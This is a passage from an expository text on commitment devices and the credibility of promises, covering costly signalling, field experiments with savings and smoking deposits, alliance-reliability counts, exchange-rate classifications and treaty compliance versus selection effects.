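A breach gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round. When d is 0.5, those later losses are worth 2 today, which equals the gain. If a partner notices a breach only half the time, d has to be at least two-thirds to deter a breach. A low d can reflect impatience or a fair chance that there won't be a next round, so a firm close to bankruptcy has less reason to keep its promises even if its directors are patient.

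The calculation shows that cooperation can last, but two partners who expect the worst of each other still have no reason to start. The threat to stop cooperating forever is itself time-inconsistent, because after a breach both partners would do better to forgive and go back to 3 each. A partner who expects forgiveness has less to fear from cheating.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

A party can also use a device to persuade others that it means what it says. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can show their resolve in a crisis. They can *sink costs* by spending money at the start, for example on mobilising troops, that they won't get back whatever happens. They can also *tie hands*, which means they face a penalty later, and only if they fail to follow through. A public threat can tie hands if voters punish leaders who back down.

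Sunk costs give a party no new reason to keep its word, because the money is gone either way. They can only reveal something about the party. A costly signal separates sincere parties from insincere ones only if it costs more than being believed is worth to an insincere party, but no more than it is worth to a sincere one. Suppose a retailer's trust is worth £10 million to a firm that will keep its testing promise, but only £4 million to a firm that will break it, because the retailer will eventually find out and drop that firm. If a signal costs £6 million, only the sincere firm will pay for it. A signal would not separate them at £3 million, which both would pay, or at £12 million, which neither would. If the retailer would never find out, trust might be worth more to the insincere firm, which could also sell earlier by breaking its promise, and then no sunk cost would separate the two.

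Tying hands, or accepting a penalty for breaking a promise, can separate sincere parties from insincere ones more cheaply than an upfront payment, because a sincere party is unlikely to pay the penalty. Suppose each firm can post a £6 million bond that it loses if the retailer discovers a breach. The sincere firm sees a 5% chance of an accidental breach, so the bond costs it £0.3 million on average. The insincere firm sees an 80% chance of losing the bond, at an average cost of £4.8 million, which is more than the £4 million it would gain from being trusted. It could also post the bond and then keep the promise. If that were profitable, the retailer could no longer tell from the bond which firm was sincere, but it might not mind, because both firms would keep the promise.

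In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they tie their hands or sink costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon found it puzzling that real leaders sometimes bluff. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) offers one explanation. Mobilising troops costs money whatever happens, but it also makes fighting more attractive by improving the chance of winning. When a model includes both effects, bluffing can be worthwhile.

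*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) separates two questions that Fearon's distinction combines: when the party incurs the cost, and whether the cost depends on what it does later. Separating them gives four kinds of cost.

| | The party pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk cost: building a nuclear base in an ally's country | Reducible cost: a deposit the party recovers by keeping its word |
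| **Paid later** | Instalment cost: upkeep of the base, about $260 million a year on Quek's estimate | Tied hands: a penalty for breaking its word |

In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made a promise or threat more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. This is encouraging for the design of low-cost devices, although credibility in an experiment is only a belief about what someone will do. Field experiments in the Philippines tested whether devices change what people do.

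### Two field experiments

For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank on the island of Mindanao. They surveyed 1,777 current or former clients and offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that locked up their savings until a date or an amount that the client had set. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, so the lock was the only reason to choose it. Other clients received either no offer or only a visit encouraging them to save in the usual way.

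Of the 710 clients, 202 (28.4%) opened the account. After twelve months, average savings had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to receive the offer than in the control group, a difference of 81 percentage points relative to savings before the experiment. The first group's average includes people who turned the account down, so the difference doesn't just reflect the habits of those who wanted it.

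In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Giné, Karlan and Zinman offered smokers an account into which they paid money for six months before taking a urine test for nicotine and a substance the body makes from it. Smokers who passed got their money back; otherwise it went to charity. Only 11% accepted the offer. Smokers who were randomly offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, and the difference persisted in surprise tests after a year.

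The three-point effect is an average that includes the 89% of smokers who declined the offer. If the offer affected only those who accepted it, roughly 27 in every 100 of them quit because of it (3 divided by 0.11, both rounded figures). *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reports that 66% of those who accepted failed to quit. About 34 in 100 therefore kept their commitment, of whom perhaps 7 would have quit anyway. The money at stake may not explain the whole effect, because some smokers also had frequent visits from deposit collectors, and J-PAL notes that nobody knows how much those visits helped.

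The smoking deposit is a *hard* device because it takes away money or options if the person fails, whereas a *soft* device relies mainly on psychology. The same trial offered other smokers cue cards to help them resist cravings. More than 99% accepted the cards, but fewer than half could remember and find them a year later, and the cards had no effect on quitting.

The savings account strictly limited withdrawals but didn't oblige clients to keep paying in. Most clients also bought a locked money box to which only the bank had the key, which Ashraf and colleagues call a weak barrier because the box was easy to break. The 62 clients who chose a target amount had the stricter version of the account, since they couldn't withdraw their money until they had saved that amount. Even they could in principle have borrowed the missing sum for five minutes to unlock the account, though the researchers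 found no sign that anyone did.

Soft devices can work. Ashraf and colleagues describe an American plan, Save More Tomorrow, in which employees agreed to put part of their future pay rises into retirement savings but could change their minds. Participants' savings rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of income over 40 months. But they had chosen to join, so part of the rise may reflect who they were rather than the plan's effect.

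72% of the bank clients and 89% of the smokers who were offered a hard device turned it down. Some did not want to save more or quit, and others may have trusted themselves to do it without help or feared that bad luck would cost them money. Declining a device is therefore weak evidence of insincerity. Accepting one doesn't guarantee success, since two-thirds of the smokers who put money at risk failed to quit.

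### Binding a government

A government is harder to bind than a smoker because it usually makes the rules. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that England succeeded in binding its government after the revolution of 1688. The Stuart kings had forced subjects to lend them money and failed to repay on time, so lenders were wary. After 1688 the king could not raise taxes without Parliament, where the kind of wealthy people who lent to the state had influence, and he could not dismiss judges as easily. Breaking a promise to lenders now required the consent of people who would lose by it. The state could soon borrow far more than before, which North and Weingast took as evidence that lenders believed its promises.

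Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh reported in 2006 that interest rates on British government debt stayed high and volatile for about four decades after the Glorious Revolution. This is a serious objection to the claim that the new constitution made repayment credible, because lenders should then have accepted lower rates much sooner. Britain was often at war in those years, which would have made any government a riskier borrower, so the objection doesn't show that the constitution had no effect. It does suggest that lenders wanted to see a long record of repayment before they trusted the institutions. Lenders also had reason to be cautious because Parliament could still vote to default.

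Governments can try to get around this problem by making commitments abroad. In *Locking in Democracy*, Ginsburg treats constitutions as devices that restrict later politicians, and argues that writing international law into them can put a policy beyond the control of any domestic actor. This should appeal most to new democracies, whose citizens and foreign partners can't yet be sure that democracy will last. Ginsburg's evidence suggests that new democracies tend to be more open to customary international law, which binds states through general practice without a written treaty.

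How firmly a treaty binds a state at home depends on domestic law. Dutch courts must set aside a statute that conflicts with a treaty. In Britain, Parliament may pass statutes that conflict with earlier treaties, and in the United States a later statute can override a treaty domestically. The state may then breach international law, but its own courts will apply the statute.

The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, has stronger enforcement powers than most human rights treaties provide. Dutton observes in *Explaining State Commitment to the International Criminal Court* that many of those treaties require little more than reports from the states themselves, so a state can join with no intention of complying. But the court's prosecutor can, with the judges' approval, open a case against a member's citizens if the member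 won't genuinely prosecute them itself, and the court decides whether a national trial was a sham.

Dutton expects members of the International Criminal Court to be mainly states that already behave well and have little to fear from it. Beth Simmons and Allison Danner argued in 2010 that non-democracies with recent civil wars were the most likely to join, because they wanted to limit their own ability to commit atrocities. In their view, the court restrains its members as well as screening them. If Dutton is right, it mostly screens them, and a clean record among members owes less to the court than it appears to.

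### Leaving a way out

A hard device can force a party to do something that has become foolish or even disastrous. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) argues that states understand this danger and mostly avoid tying their hands over war, because fighting the wrong war would be so damaging. They prefer to sink costs, which leaves them free to stay out. Reiter finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains flexible language that lets a member stay out of an ally's war without breaking the treaty. The NATO treaty, for example, commits each member to assist an ally under attack by taking "such action as it deems necessary".

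This challenges Fearon's conclusion that leaders do better by tying their hands, at least as a description of what leaders do. It doesn't show that tying hands is ineffective. Reiter thinks leaders avoid some of these devices precisely because they would work. He also limits the argument to commitments to go to war, where leaders have much more to lose than a trade minister who may regret a tariff promise.

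Trade agreements often deal with that regret through an *escape clause*, which lets a party suspend a promise under stated conditions. World Trade Organization rules, for example, let a government temporarily restrict imports if a surge of them seriously injures a domestic industry. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in 2001 that such clauses help states reach agreements and keep them, provided that a government must give something up to use one. Otherwise, governments would use the clause whenever an industry complained. Without any escape clause, a government under heavy pressure might abandon the whole agreement.

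The Philippine savings account had a well-designed escape clause. Clients could withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but they had to prove it with a hospital bill, a death certificate or an official document. Nobody used the clause in the first six months. It covered real emergencies without letting clients judge for themselves whether they had one, whereas the NATO wording leaves the judgement to the party that would have to fight.

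### Who can release the party

A practical way to judge any of these devices is to ask who can release the party from it and whether that person would want to.

| Device | Who can release the party |
|---|---|
| A testing policy announced by the firm's board | The board, at its next meeting |
| A testing promise in a contract with a retailer | The retailer |
| The locked savings account | The bank, if the client shows the required documents |
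| A treaty's force in British courts | Parliament, by passing a statute |
| Membership of the International Criminal Court | The state itself, on a year's notice, though not for crimes committed while it was a member |

The board's policy binds the firm least, because the people it restrains can cancel it. The retailer's contract is stronger, but the firm may be able to buy its way out. If an early sale would bring in £2 million and the retailer would lose only £500,000 by agreeing to it, both can gain from a deal to waive the promise. The buyers of the untested product have no say in that deal, so if the promise is meant to protect them, the power to waive it should belong to someone who shares their interest.

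Withdrawing from a commitment device doesn't always end liability for earlier acts. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in March 2019. Six years later, police in Manila arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte on the court's warrant, over killings from before the withdrawal took effect, and the government sent him to The Hague. But by then Duterte had fallen out with the government in power, and a friendlier one might well have ignored the warrant.

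Whether a party cares about its word matters much less when nobody who wants to release it from the promise can do so. The condition for keeping a promise leaves out conscience. It could be added, since students in Vanberg's experiment gave up money to keep promises that nobody could enforce, but it would change the outcome only when the other costs are close to the gain. Until its bond expires, a firm that would certainly lose £6 million by selling early for a £2 million gain will wait whether or not its directors care about the promise, so its customers are equally safe in both cases.

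## How kept and broken promises are counted

Customers who can't see a firm's motives can at least count the promises it has kept. But two careful people can calculate very different compliance rates from the same record.

Suppose the firm with the testing promise has made twelve public promises. Six, such as a promise to recall any batch in which a laboratory found lead, depended on an event that never happened. Of the other six, the firm kept three, broke one, and rewrote two before they were due. For instance, it changed "we will publish every test result by June" to "we will publish test results when practicable".

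| Counting rule | Promises counted as kept | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every promise the firm didn't break counts as kept | 11 of 12 | 92% |
| Only promises that fell due in their original form count at all | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| The same, but each rewritten promise counts as a failure | 3 of 6 | 50% |

The firm will probably advertise the 92%. It could raise that figure to 96% (23 of 24) by making twelve more promises about events that will never happen. The second rule leaves out untested promises, but it rewards a firm for rewriting a promise before the deadline. If the firm had also rewritten the promise it broke, a week before the deadline, it would have scored three out of three. Under the third rule, the same rewrite would have left its rate at 50%. But the third rule also lowers a firm's score for harmless changes, such as moving a deadline from June to May.

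Anyone who publishes a percentage should therefore also publish the counts, such as three kept, one broken, two revised and six untested, so that readers can apply whichever scoring rule suits their purpose. Readers also need to know whether the scorer counted promises or the occasions on which they applied. Suppose the firm's only promise was to wait for the laboratory before every launch, and it waited before 19 of 20. It complied on 95% of occasions, but a count of promises would show one broken and none kept.

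### What to record about each promise

| Entry | What the scorer records | What to do in awkward cases |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The exact wording on the day the party made the promise | Use later versions only as evidence of a revision |
| Trigger | The event that makes the promise apply, and whether it happened | Don't rely on the party's own view of whether it happened |
| Conduct due | What the party then had to do | If the wording has two reasonable readings, score both |
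| Deadline | The date by which the party had to do it | If there is none, choose a reasonable date before looking at what the party did |
| Outcome | Kept, partly kept, broken, revised or untested | Note the reason for a failure separately |

"Partly kept" applies to a promise with separable parts, for example when the firm publishes results for nine of its ten products. "Broken" includes failures without bad faith, so the distributor's early sale counts as a broken promise.

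"Revised" needs a stricter definition, because a party has most reason to rewrite a promise just before keeping it becomes a burden. The label should apply only if the party changed the text before the triggering event or, for a promise with a fixed date, before that date. A firm that rewrites its recall promise after the laboratory has found lead, and then recalls nothing, has broken the original promise. The scorer should also note whether the revision made the promise stronger or weaker.

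The scheme measures compliance, so it may count a promise as kept when the party would have done the same thing without promising. Applying it also takes a good deal of judgement, as political scientists found when they tried to count how often states honour their alliances.

### Whether allies come to each other's aid

Researchers usually look for wars involving a state with an ally, then check what the ally did. In 1980 Alan Ned Sabrosky published one of the first such counts, covering 1816 to 1965. Allies had honoured their alliances by fighting together in only 27% of cases, according to *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. A second early study put the figure at 23%. These numbers were hard to reconcile with theories that states sign costly treaties because they mean to keep them.

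Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, suspected that the counting method was at fault. Many treaties apply only to a war with a particular enemy or in a particular region, and many do not require anyone to fight. They asked what each treaty required and whether the war had triggered it. They counted a commitment as honoured if the ally fought alongside its partner or stayed neutral, as promised, or if it had promised only neutrality but joined its partner's side. An ally violated the treaty if it failed to send promised help or fought against its partner. By these rules, alliances were reliable 74.5% of the time.

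Reading the treaties can greatly raise the measured rate of kept promises. In an invented set of 100 cases, a state with an ally goes to war. The ally joins in 25 of them, so the simple rate is 25%. In another 40, the treaty does not apply, perhaps because it names a different enemy. In 20, the ally has promised only to stay neutral, and does. In the remaining 15, the treaty requires the ally to fight, and it doesn't. The ally therefore does what the treaty requires in 45 of the 60 cases where it applies, or 75%.

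Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann used the same approach in 2018 and extended the period to 2003. Storm reports that they found states fulfilled only 50% of their alliance commitments, and 41% of those in defence pacts (promises to help an ally under attack). The most recent estimate, from Chiba, Johnson and Leeds's *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (2025), is higher. Using updated data and several sets of coding rules, they estimate that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by wars over two hundred years.

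| Study | Wars covered | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Whether allies fought together | 27% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | Whether each ally did what its treaty required | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Much the same, over a longer period | 50% |
| Chiba and colleagues | About 200 years | Treaty requirements, with updated data and alternative rules | About two-thirds |

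The treaty texts explain most of the jump from the first row to the second. The later fall comes largely from the years after 1945. Storm counts 59 tests of alliances in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data before 1945 and 43 from 1945 on, and says about 14% of the defence alliances in the later group were honoured. If 41% of all defence alliances were honoured, the rate before 1945 must have been roughly 60%. The mix of promises probably matters too, since it is usually easier to stay out of a war than to join one.

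Those 43 tests are not all independent. Six come from the Six-Day War of 1967, and the Arab League appears in the list seven times, each time as a violator. Chiba and colleagues also find lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but they attribute the low figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases. They report separate estimates for alliances and for individual allies, which can differ a lot. If four out of five members send troops and the fifth does not, a scorer can record one violated alliance or four reliable allies.

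### When the coding decides the verdict

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann counted a state as having joined a war if it contributed at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 people in battle. The version of the war data they used did not list New Zealand as a participant in the Korean War, so they counted its alliance with Australia and the United States as violated. A later version lists New Zealand, and Storm points out that the alliance would then count as honoured.

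The same threshold produces a much odder result for the United States. Storm examined the American cases one by one and kept five in which another state could have called on an American promise of defence between 1945 and 2003. The data count all five as violations. Two come from the 1969 Football War between El Salvador and Honduras, when the United States was bound to both sides through the same regional treaties and could not have fought for one without fighting against the other. These two cases can be scored as broken promises, but they are little evidence of whether the United States keeps promises it is able to keep.

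The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 is harder to classify. Under their treaty, the United States and Taiwan would each "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes" if the other's territory in the western Pacific came under armed attack. That August, mainland China began shelling Kinmen and Matsu, small Taiwanese-held islands near its coast, and the shelling cut off their supplies. The United States sent artillery, as well as air-to-air missiles that helped Taiwan's pilots win air battles, and American ships escorted Taiwan's supply boats. But American forces did not join the fighting on the scale that the coding rule required, so the case counts as a violation.

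| Entry | The United States in 1958 |
|---|---|
| Text | Each party "would act to meet the common danger" |
| Trigger | An armed attack; the islands counted if Taiwan's own defence depended on them, as senior American officials thought it did |
| Conduct due | Some action, though the treaty did not specify what kind or how much |
| Deadline | None |
| Outcome | Kept, if arms and escorts were enough; broken or partly kept, if the treaty required force |

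Some analysts think the treaty left the United States free not to use force. Storm notes that the few detailed legal analyses tend to disagree. "Kept" or "partly kept" seems fairer than "violated", given what the United States did and how little the text specified. But if scorers give parties the benefit of vague wording, a government could get a perfect record by signing only vague treaties. Scorers who do this should therefore also record how little the promise required.

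### The promises that nobody tested

The alliance studies leave out untested promises, as does the 75% row of the table for the firm's twelve promises. This matters more for recent alliances. Storm calculates that war tested 53% of the defence alliances active before 1945, but only 19% of those active between 1945 and 2003. NATO's mutual-defence clause is not among the tests. Its members invoked it after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but Berkemeier and Fuhrmann counted only wars between states.

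The alliances tested by war are not a random sample. Alastair Smith argued in 1995 that aggressors attack states whose allies look unlikely to help. Stephen Long explains in *A Winning Proposition?* that unreliable alliances are therefore overrepresented in wars, so the observed rate understates how reliable alliances are in general. Storm would also credit an alliance with reliability when it deters an attack. But in a count of kept promises, an alliance that was never attacked is more accurately recorded as untested, because the absence of a war doesn't show whether the alliance deterred an enemy or had none to deter.

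Counting untested promises as kept would also favour parties whose promises are rarely tested. Nieman and Gibler, writing for the site Political Violence at a Glance, argue that democracies may look like better allies only because they tend to be in peaceful regions, where nobody calls on their commitments. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds, 2003) avoids giving credit for untested promises by examining only alliances whose obligations a war had triggered. It found that non-democracies were more likely to violate them, as were major powers and states whose power or way of making policy had changed since they signed. The wars that tested democratic alliances may still have differed from those that tested other alliances.

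### What governments say about their currencies

A promise about a currency can be checked every day, whereas researchers who study alliances have to wait for a war. Under a *peg*, a government promises to hold its currency at a set price in another currency, often the dollar. The central bank maintains that price by buying and selling currency reserves or by changing interest rates. Under a *float*, the market sets the price. For decades the International Monetary Fund (IMF) classified countries by the exchange-rate policy their governments declared, and economists relied on those labels until several of them compared the labels with what governments did.

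In *Fear of Floating* (2002), Guillermo Calvo and Carmen Reinhart used monthly data for 39 countries from 1970 to 1999 to measure how often a currency's price moved by no more than 2.5% in a month. The dollar's exchange rate against the German mark, a real float, stayed within that limit in about 59% of months, and its rate against the yen did so in about 61%. For Bolivia, Canada and India, the figure was around 95% in periods when they said they were floating.

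An exchange rate can stay steady without intervention if nothing disturbs it. Canada trades so heavily with the United States that its currency might not move much against the US dollar anyway. Calvo and Reinhart therefore looked at reserves and interest rates too. A central bank that lets its currency float has little need to use either to defend the exchange rate, so large swings in them suggest that it is intervening. They found such swings in many of the countries that said they let their currencies float.

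Eduardo Levy-Yeyati and Federico Sturzenegger used this reasoning to classify exchange rate regimes from 1974 to 2000 in *Classifying Exchange Rate Regimes: Deeds vs. Words* (2005). For each country and year, they measured how much the exchange rate moved in an average month, how much those monthly movements varied, and how much foreign reserves moved relative to the country's monetary base (roughly, its cash and bank reserves). They then used a statistical method to group similar cases.

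| Regime in practice | Average change in the rate | Variation in those changes | Movement of reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Low | Low | High |
| Crawling peg (a steady, managed slide) | High | Low | High |
| Dirty float (a float with heavy intervention) | High | High | High |
| Float | High | High | Low |
| Inconclusive | Low | Low | Low |

The last row corresponds to "untested". If neither the price nor the reserves moved, the government may have had nothing to resist, so its conduct that year is weak evidence of its policy. Levy-Yeyati and Sturzenegger also found a growing number of "hidden pegs", in which countries kept their rate fixed in practice but would not commit to it publicly. A government with a hidden peg can abandon it without breaking a promise.

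For *The Modern History of Exchange Rate Arrangements* (2004), Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff collected monthly market exchange rates for 153 countries, going back to 1946. Market rates mattered because many governments had kept an official rate at which hardly anyone could buy foreign money, while people traded at another rate on a parallel or black market. They generally judged a regime over five years rather than one. They also put most countries with annual inflation above 40% in a separate class, "freely falling", since it is hard to tell from a collapsing currency whether the government chose to float. Of the cases that the IMF listed as managed floats, 53% were in practice pegs, crawling pegs or narrow bands around another currency. Reinhart and Rogoff described the official classification as "only a little better than random".

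These two classifications often disagree as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country holds its rate still for five years except for one month, when it devalues by 20%. In the year of the devaluation, the average monthly change is about 1.7% and the standard deviation is about 5.5 percentage points, so the one-year measures do not suggest a fixed rate. But over five years the rate stood still in 59 months out of 60, which looks very much like a peg. If another country's official rate never moves while its black-market rate collapses, the official figures suggest a peg and the market figures suggest the opposite. The classifications can disagree like this without either being mistaken. An importer who can buy dollars only on the black market is better served by the market figures, while someone studying a central bank's decisions in a given year may learn more from its reserves.

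A gap between label and conduct is not always a broken promise. A government that declares a peg invites people to sign contracts and take out loans that depend on it, and they lose money if the government devalues. If it instead declares a float and then steadies its currency, it has described its policy wrongly, but it has seldom let down anyone who relied on the exchange rate moving.

Alberto Alesina and Alexander Wagner's *Choosing (and Reneging on) Exchange Rate Regimes* (2006) compared countries' official declarations with Reinhart and Rogoff's classification of their actual regimes, and distinguished two ways of departing from a declaration. Countries with poor institutions had difficulty maintaining the pegs they announced and often abandoned them. Countries with relatively good institutions tended to manage their currencies more than they had said they would. Alesina and Wagner suggest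 that these governments may have wanted to distinguish themselves from those that couldn't deliver stability. A single rate of agreement between declarations and practice would have made both groups look unreliable.

The finding about pegs doesn't show that governments with poor institutions care less about keeping their word, because they may also face larger shocks, such as sudden flight of foreign capital, and have smaller reserves to resist them. If so, some of them are more like the firm with the unruly distributor than the firm that chooses to sell early.

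## Whether the promise changed the conduct

A government that announces a currency peg and keeps it for ten years has complied, but it might have held its currency steady without the announcement. Scholars of international treaties have argued since the 1990s about how much compliance would have happened anyway, because some had taken high compliance as evidence that treaties work.

### Why high compliance looked like good news

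The American lawyer Louis Henkin famously wrote that nearly all nations keep nearly all their legal obligations nearly all the time. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, explained why that might be so. Laid out in steps, with the conclusion that their followers drew from it, the argument runs like this:

1. Decisions use up staff and time. A government can't reconsider every treaty each week, so its officials follow the existing rule unless somebody makes a strong case for breaking it.
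2. A treaty binds only states that consent to it. Years of bargaining, within governments as well as between them, fit the text to the interests of those who will have to live with it.
3. Officials accept that treaties bind them, much as most people accept that they should obey the law. Otherwise they would hardly take such trouble over the drafting.
4. States therefore tend to comply, even when nobody threatens to punish them.
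5. When they fall short, the usual reasons are vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time that social and economic changes take. Deliberate cheating is rare.
6. Since compliance is high and enforcement is weak, commitments work without enforcement, and better ones need clearer rules and technical help more than sanctions.

Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty changes the consequences of an act. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system with no treaty against it, the United States would have responded by building its own or making some similar move. Building the same system in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defences would have damaged relations between the two countries in all areas.

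They are more careful about step 4 than many people who cite them. They call the tendency to comply an assumption that is useful to people who draft treaties, and say that nobody can verify the general level of compliance. They ask how a scorer should weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

The weak point is step 2. If negotiators fit the text to what states want, then states may comply because the text requires what they were going to do anyway. Steps 1 to 5 could then all be true even if the treaty changed little.

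### How much the promise asks

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrate the problem with school orchestras. A school board member attends concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and in a neighbouring one, which hasn't. She hears equally few wrong notes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music, from Mahler to Haydn, just as states can choose which commitments they will have to keep.

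To allow for this, Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's *depth*, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They suggest estimating what states would have done either from the situation when they signed or by extending the trend from the years before. The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes of a pollutant a year and promises to emit no more than 85 million in ten years' time. Measured from the level at signing, the promise has a depth of 15 million tonnes. But if emissions were already falling by 2 million tonnes a year, the trend would bring them to 80 million without the promise, so it requires no further cut.

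Deeper promises need stronger enforcement because they are more tempting to break. In one example, Downs and colleagues model two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. A 5% cut will hold if each country can threaten the other with two periods of retaliation, but even a threat to retaliate forever can't support a cut of more than about 37%. States that can't punish each other will therefore tend to sign shallow treaties and keep them, producing a record of high compliance and little punishment, as step 6 describes.

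Some of the history fits this argument. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers, apart from those the Soviet Union was already building. The second allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and its members broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers were each nearly 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000, and one Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%. In trade, governments made retaliation against rule-breakers largely automatic when they agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers.

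This is good evidence that a high compliance rate proves little, but weaker evidence that deep promises always need enforcement. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that three arms agreements from the end of the cold war cut weapons deeply without provisions for enforcement. They hesitate to count these as counterexamples because the Soviet system that would have kept the weapons was disappearing. They may be right, but their reasoning also shows how much such judgments depend on guesses about what would have happened without the agreements.

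They call the Montreal Protocol shallow, partly because most of the cuts in emissions of ozone-damaging chemicals came before states ratified the 1987 treaty. But a chemical company that expects a ban may start cutting early because of it. When conduct changes shortly before a promise, the change could be the reason for the promise or a response to the expected promise, and the dates alone don't show which.

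### Russia's easy target

The Kyoto Protocol measured cuts in greenhouse gases against emissions in 1990, the year before the Soviet Union broke up. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* uses Russia to show how a convenient baseline can make a target easy to meet. Russia's target was to keep its emissions from 2008 to 2012 no higher than in 1990. When it ratified the treaty in 2004, its emissions were already about a third below the 1990 level because Soviet industry had collapsed. Russia could have raised its emissions by roughly half and still complied. A scorer would have to record the promise as kept, even though it required no cut in emissions.

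Negotiators know how much a baseline matters. In the talks on a treaty against acid rain, the United States argued for requiring countries to use the best available technology, which its industry had largely installed. A percentage cut from current emissions would have been harder for the United States because it had already made the cheapest reductions.

The same work then gives the reverse warning, that a poor compliance rate can hide a real effect, as with the firm that broke its testing promise five times but would have sold far more untested products without it. There are several reasons to expect such cases among states:

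- A government may join a treaty expecting to fall short, because it wants the foreign help that comes with membership or wants to put pressure on its successors.
- Many environmental treaties reserve penalties for deliberate or flagrant breaches and offer help to members that tried and failed. A member then gains by trying harder, even if it never quite complies.
- A state that breaks a vague rule may be arguing for a different reading of it, which a state indifferent to the rule would have no reason to do.

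These reasons show only that promises can be effective even if they are often broken. A government that has broken its promises can't cite these reasons as evidence that the promises worked. It would still need to show what it would have done if it hadn't made them.

### Comparing signers with everyone else

The obvious way to estimate a promise's effect is to compare the parties that made it with parties that didn't. In an invented example, emissions fall by 20% among countries that signed a treaty and by 18% among those that didn't. The signers may cite the full 20%, but at most 2 percentage points of it seem to be due to the treaty.

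Even an "at most" estimate of the treaty's effect assumes that, without the treaty, the signers would have cut their emissions by at least as much as the other countries did.

| Cut the signers would have made without the treaty | Effect of the treaty |
|---|---|
| 18%, the same as the others | 2 points |
| 19.5%, because they were already keener | 0.5 points |
| 22%, but signing made them complacent | −2 points |
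| 12%, because their heavy industry was growing | 8 points |

The assumption is reasonable if the keenest countries sign first. It fails if the countries with the worst problems sign because they want help, as in the last row. It can also fail if the treaty changed what countries that didn't sign did. For example, if the treaty created a market for cleaner machinery that every country then bought, some of the 18% is also due to the treaty.

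Data from before the treaty help show whether it changed conduct. If the future signers were already cutting emissions 2 points faster than the others in the decade before it, the gap afterwards is probably a continuation of the earlier one. But countries often sign just when something else has changed, such as the party in power, and even a long record from before that change doesn't show what would have happened after it without the treaty.

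If the parties that sign a commitment are mostly those already inclined to keep it, signers will comply more often than non-signers even when the commitment changes nothing. This is a *selection effect*, and it can be large. Imagine 100 states, half of them keen on open trade and half lukewarm. Of the keen states, 80% sign a treaty against trade restrictions, and 20% impose restrictions whether or not they have signed. Of the lukewarm states, 20% sign, and 70% impose restrictions whether or not they have signed. The signers are then 40 keen states and 10 lukewarm ones, and 15 of these 50 (30%) impose restrictions. Of the 50 non-signers, 30 (60%) do. The treaty appears to halve the rate of restrictions, but it has not changed any state's conduct.

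If researchers could measure keenness, they could compare keen signers with keen non-signers and see that the treaty did nothing. Often they can't measure it, and this problem was the main issue in a dispute over one article of a monetary treaty.

### The dispute over Article VIII

Governments short of foreign currency sometimes ration it, so the central bank may refuse to sell an importer the dollars it needs to pay a debt abroad. Members that accept Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for imports, services, interest and other current transactions. New members could keep existing restrictions indefinitely under transitional rules. Accepting Article VIII is voluntary but permanent. The IMF doesn't reward members for accepting it and rarely punishes those that later break it.

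Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that the promise works through reputation, because traders and investors have a reason to take their business elsewhere when a government breaks a clear legal promise. Using data on up to 133 IMF members between 1967 and 1997, she found that governments tended to accept and obey the article when others in their region did, and that those with a reputation for the rule of law at home complied more.

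Governments that had accepted the article restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations (26%), while the others did so in 1,326 of 1,746 (76%). Simmons attributed only part of this 50-point gap to the treaty. After allowing for measured differences such as economic growth and currency reserves, she estimated that acceptance made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. The estimated effect was largest in the second year after a government had last restricted payments.

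von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data to argue that most of this effect was selection. The IMF usually encouraged members to accept Article VIII only after they had removed their restrictions. Accordingly, among states that eventually signed, the share restricting payments fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the last four years before signing. In those years, once she had allowed for measured differences, they behaved much like states that had already signed. Restrictions then became somewhat more common again about two years after signing. States that would one day sign also restricted payments less than states that never signed, even long beforehand.

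Von Stein suspected a hidden cause, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, which would make it both more likely to sign and less likely to restrict payments. Her selection model tries to detect a cause of this kind without measuring it:

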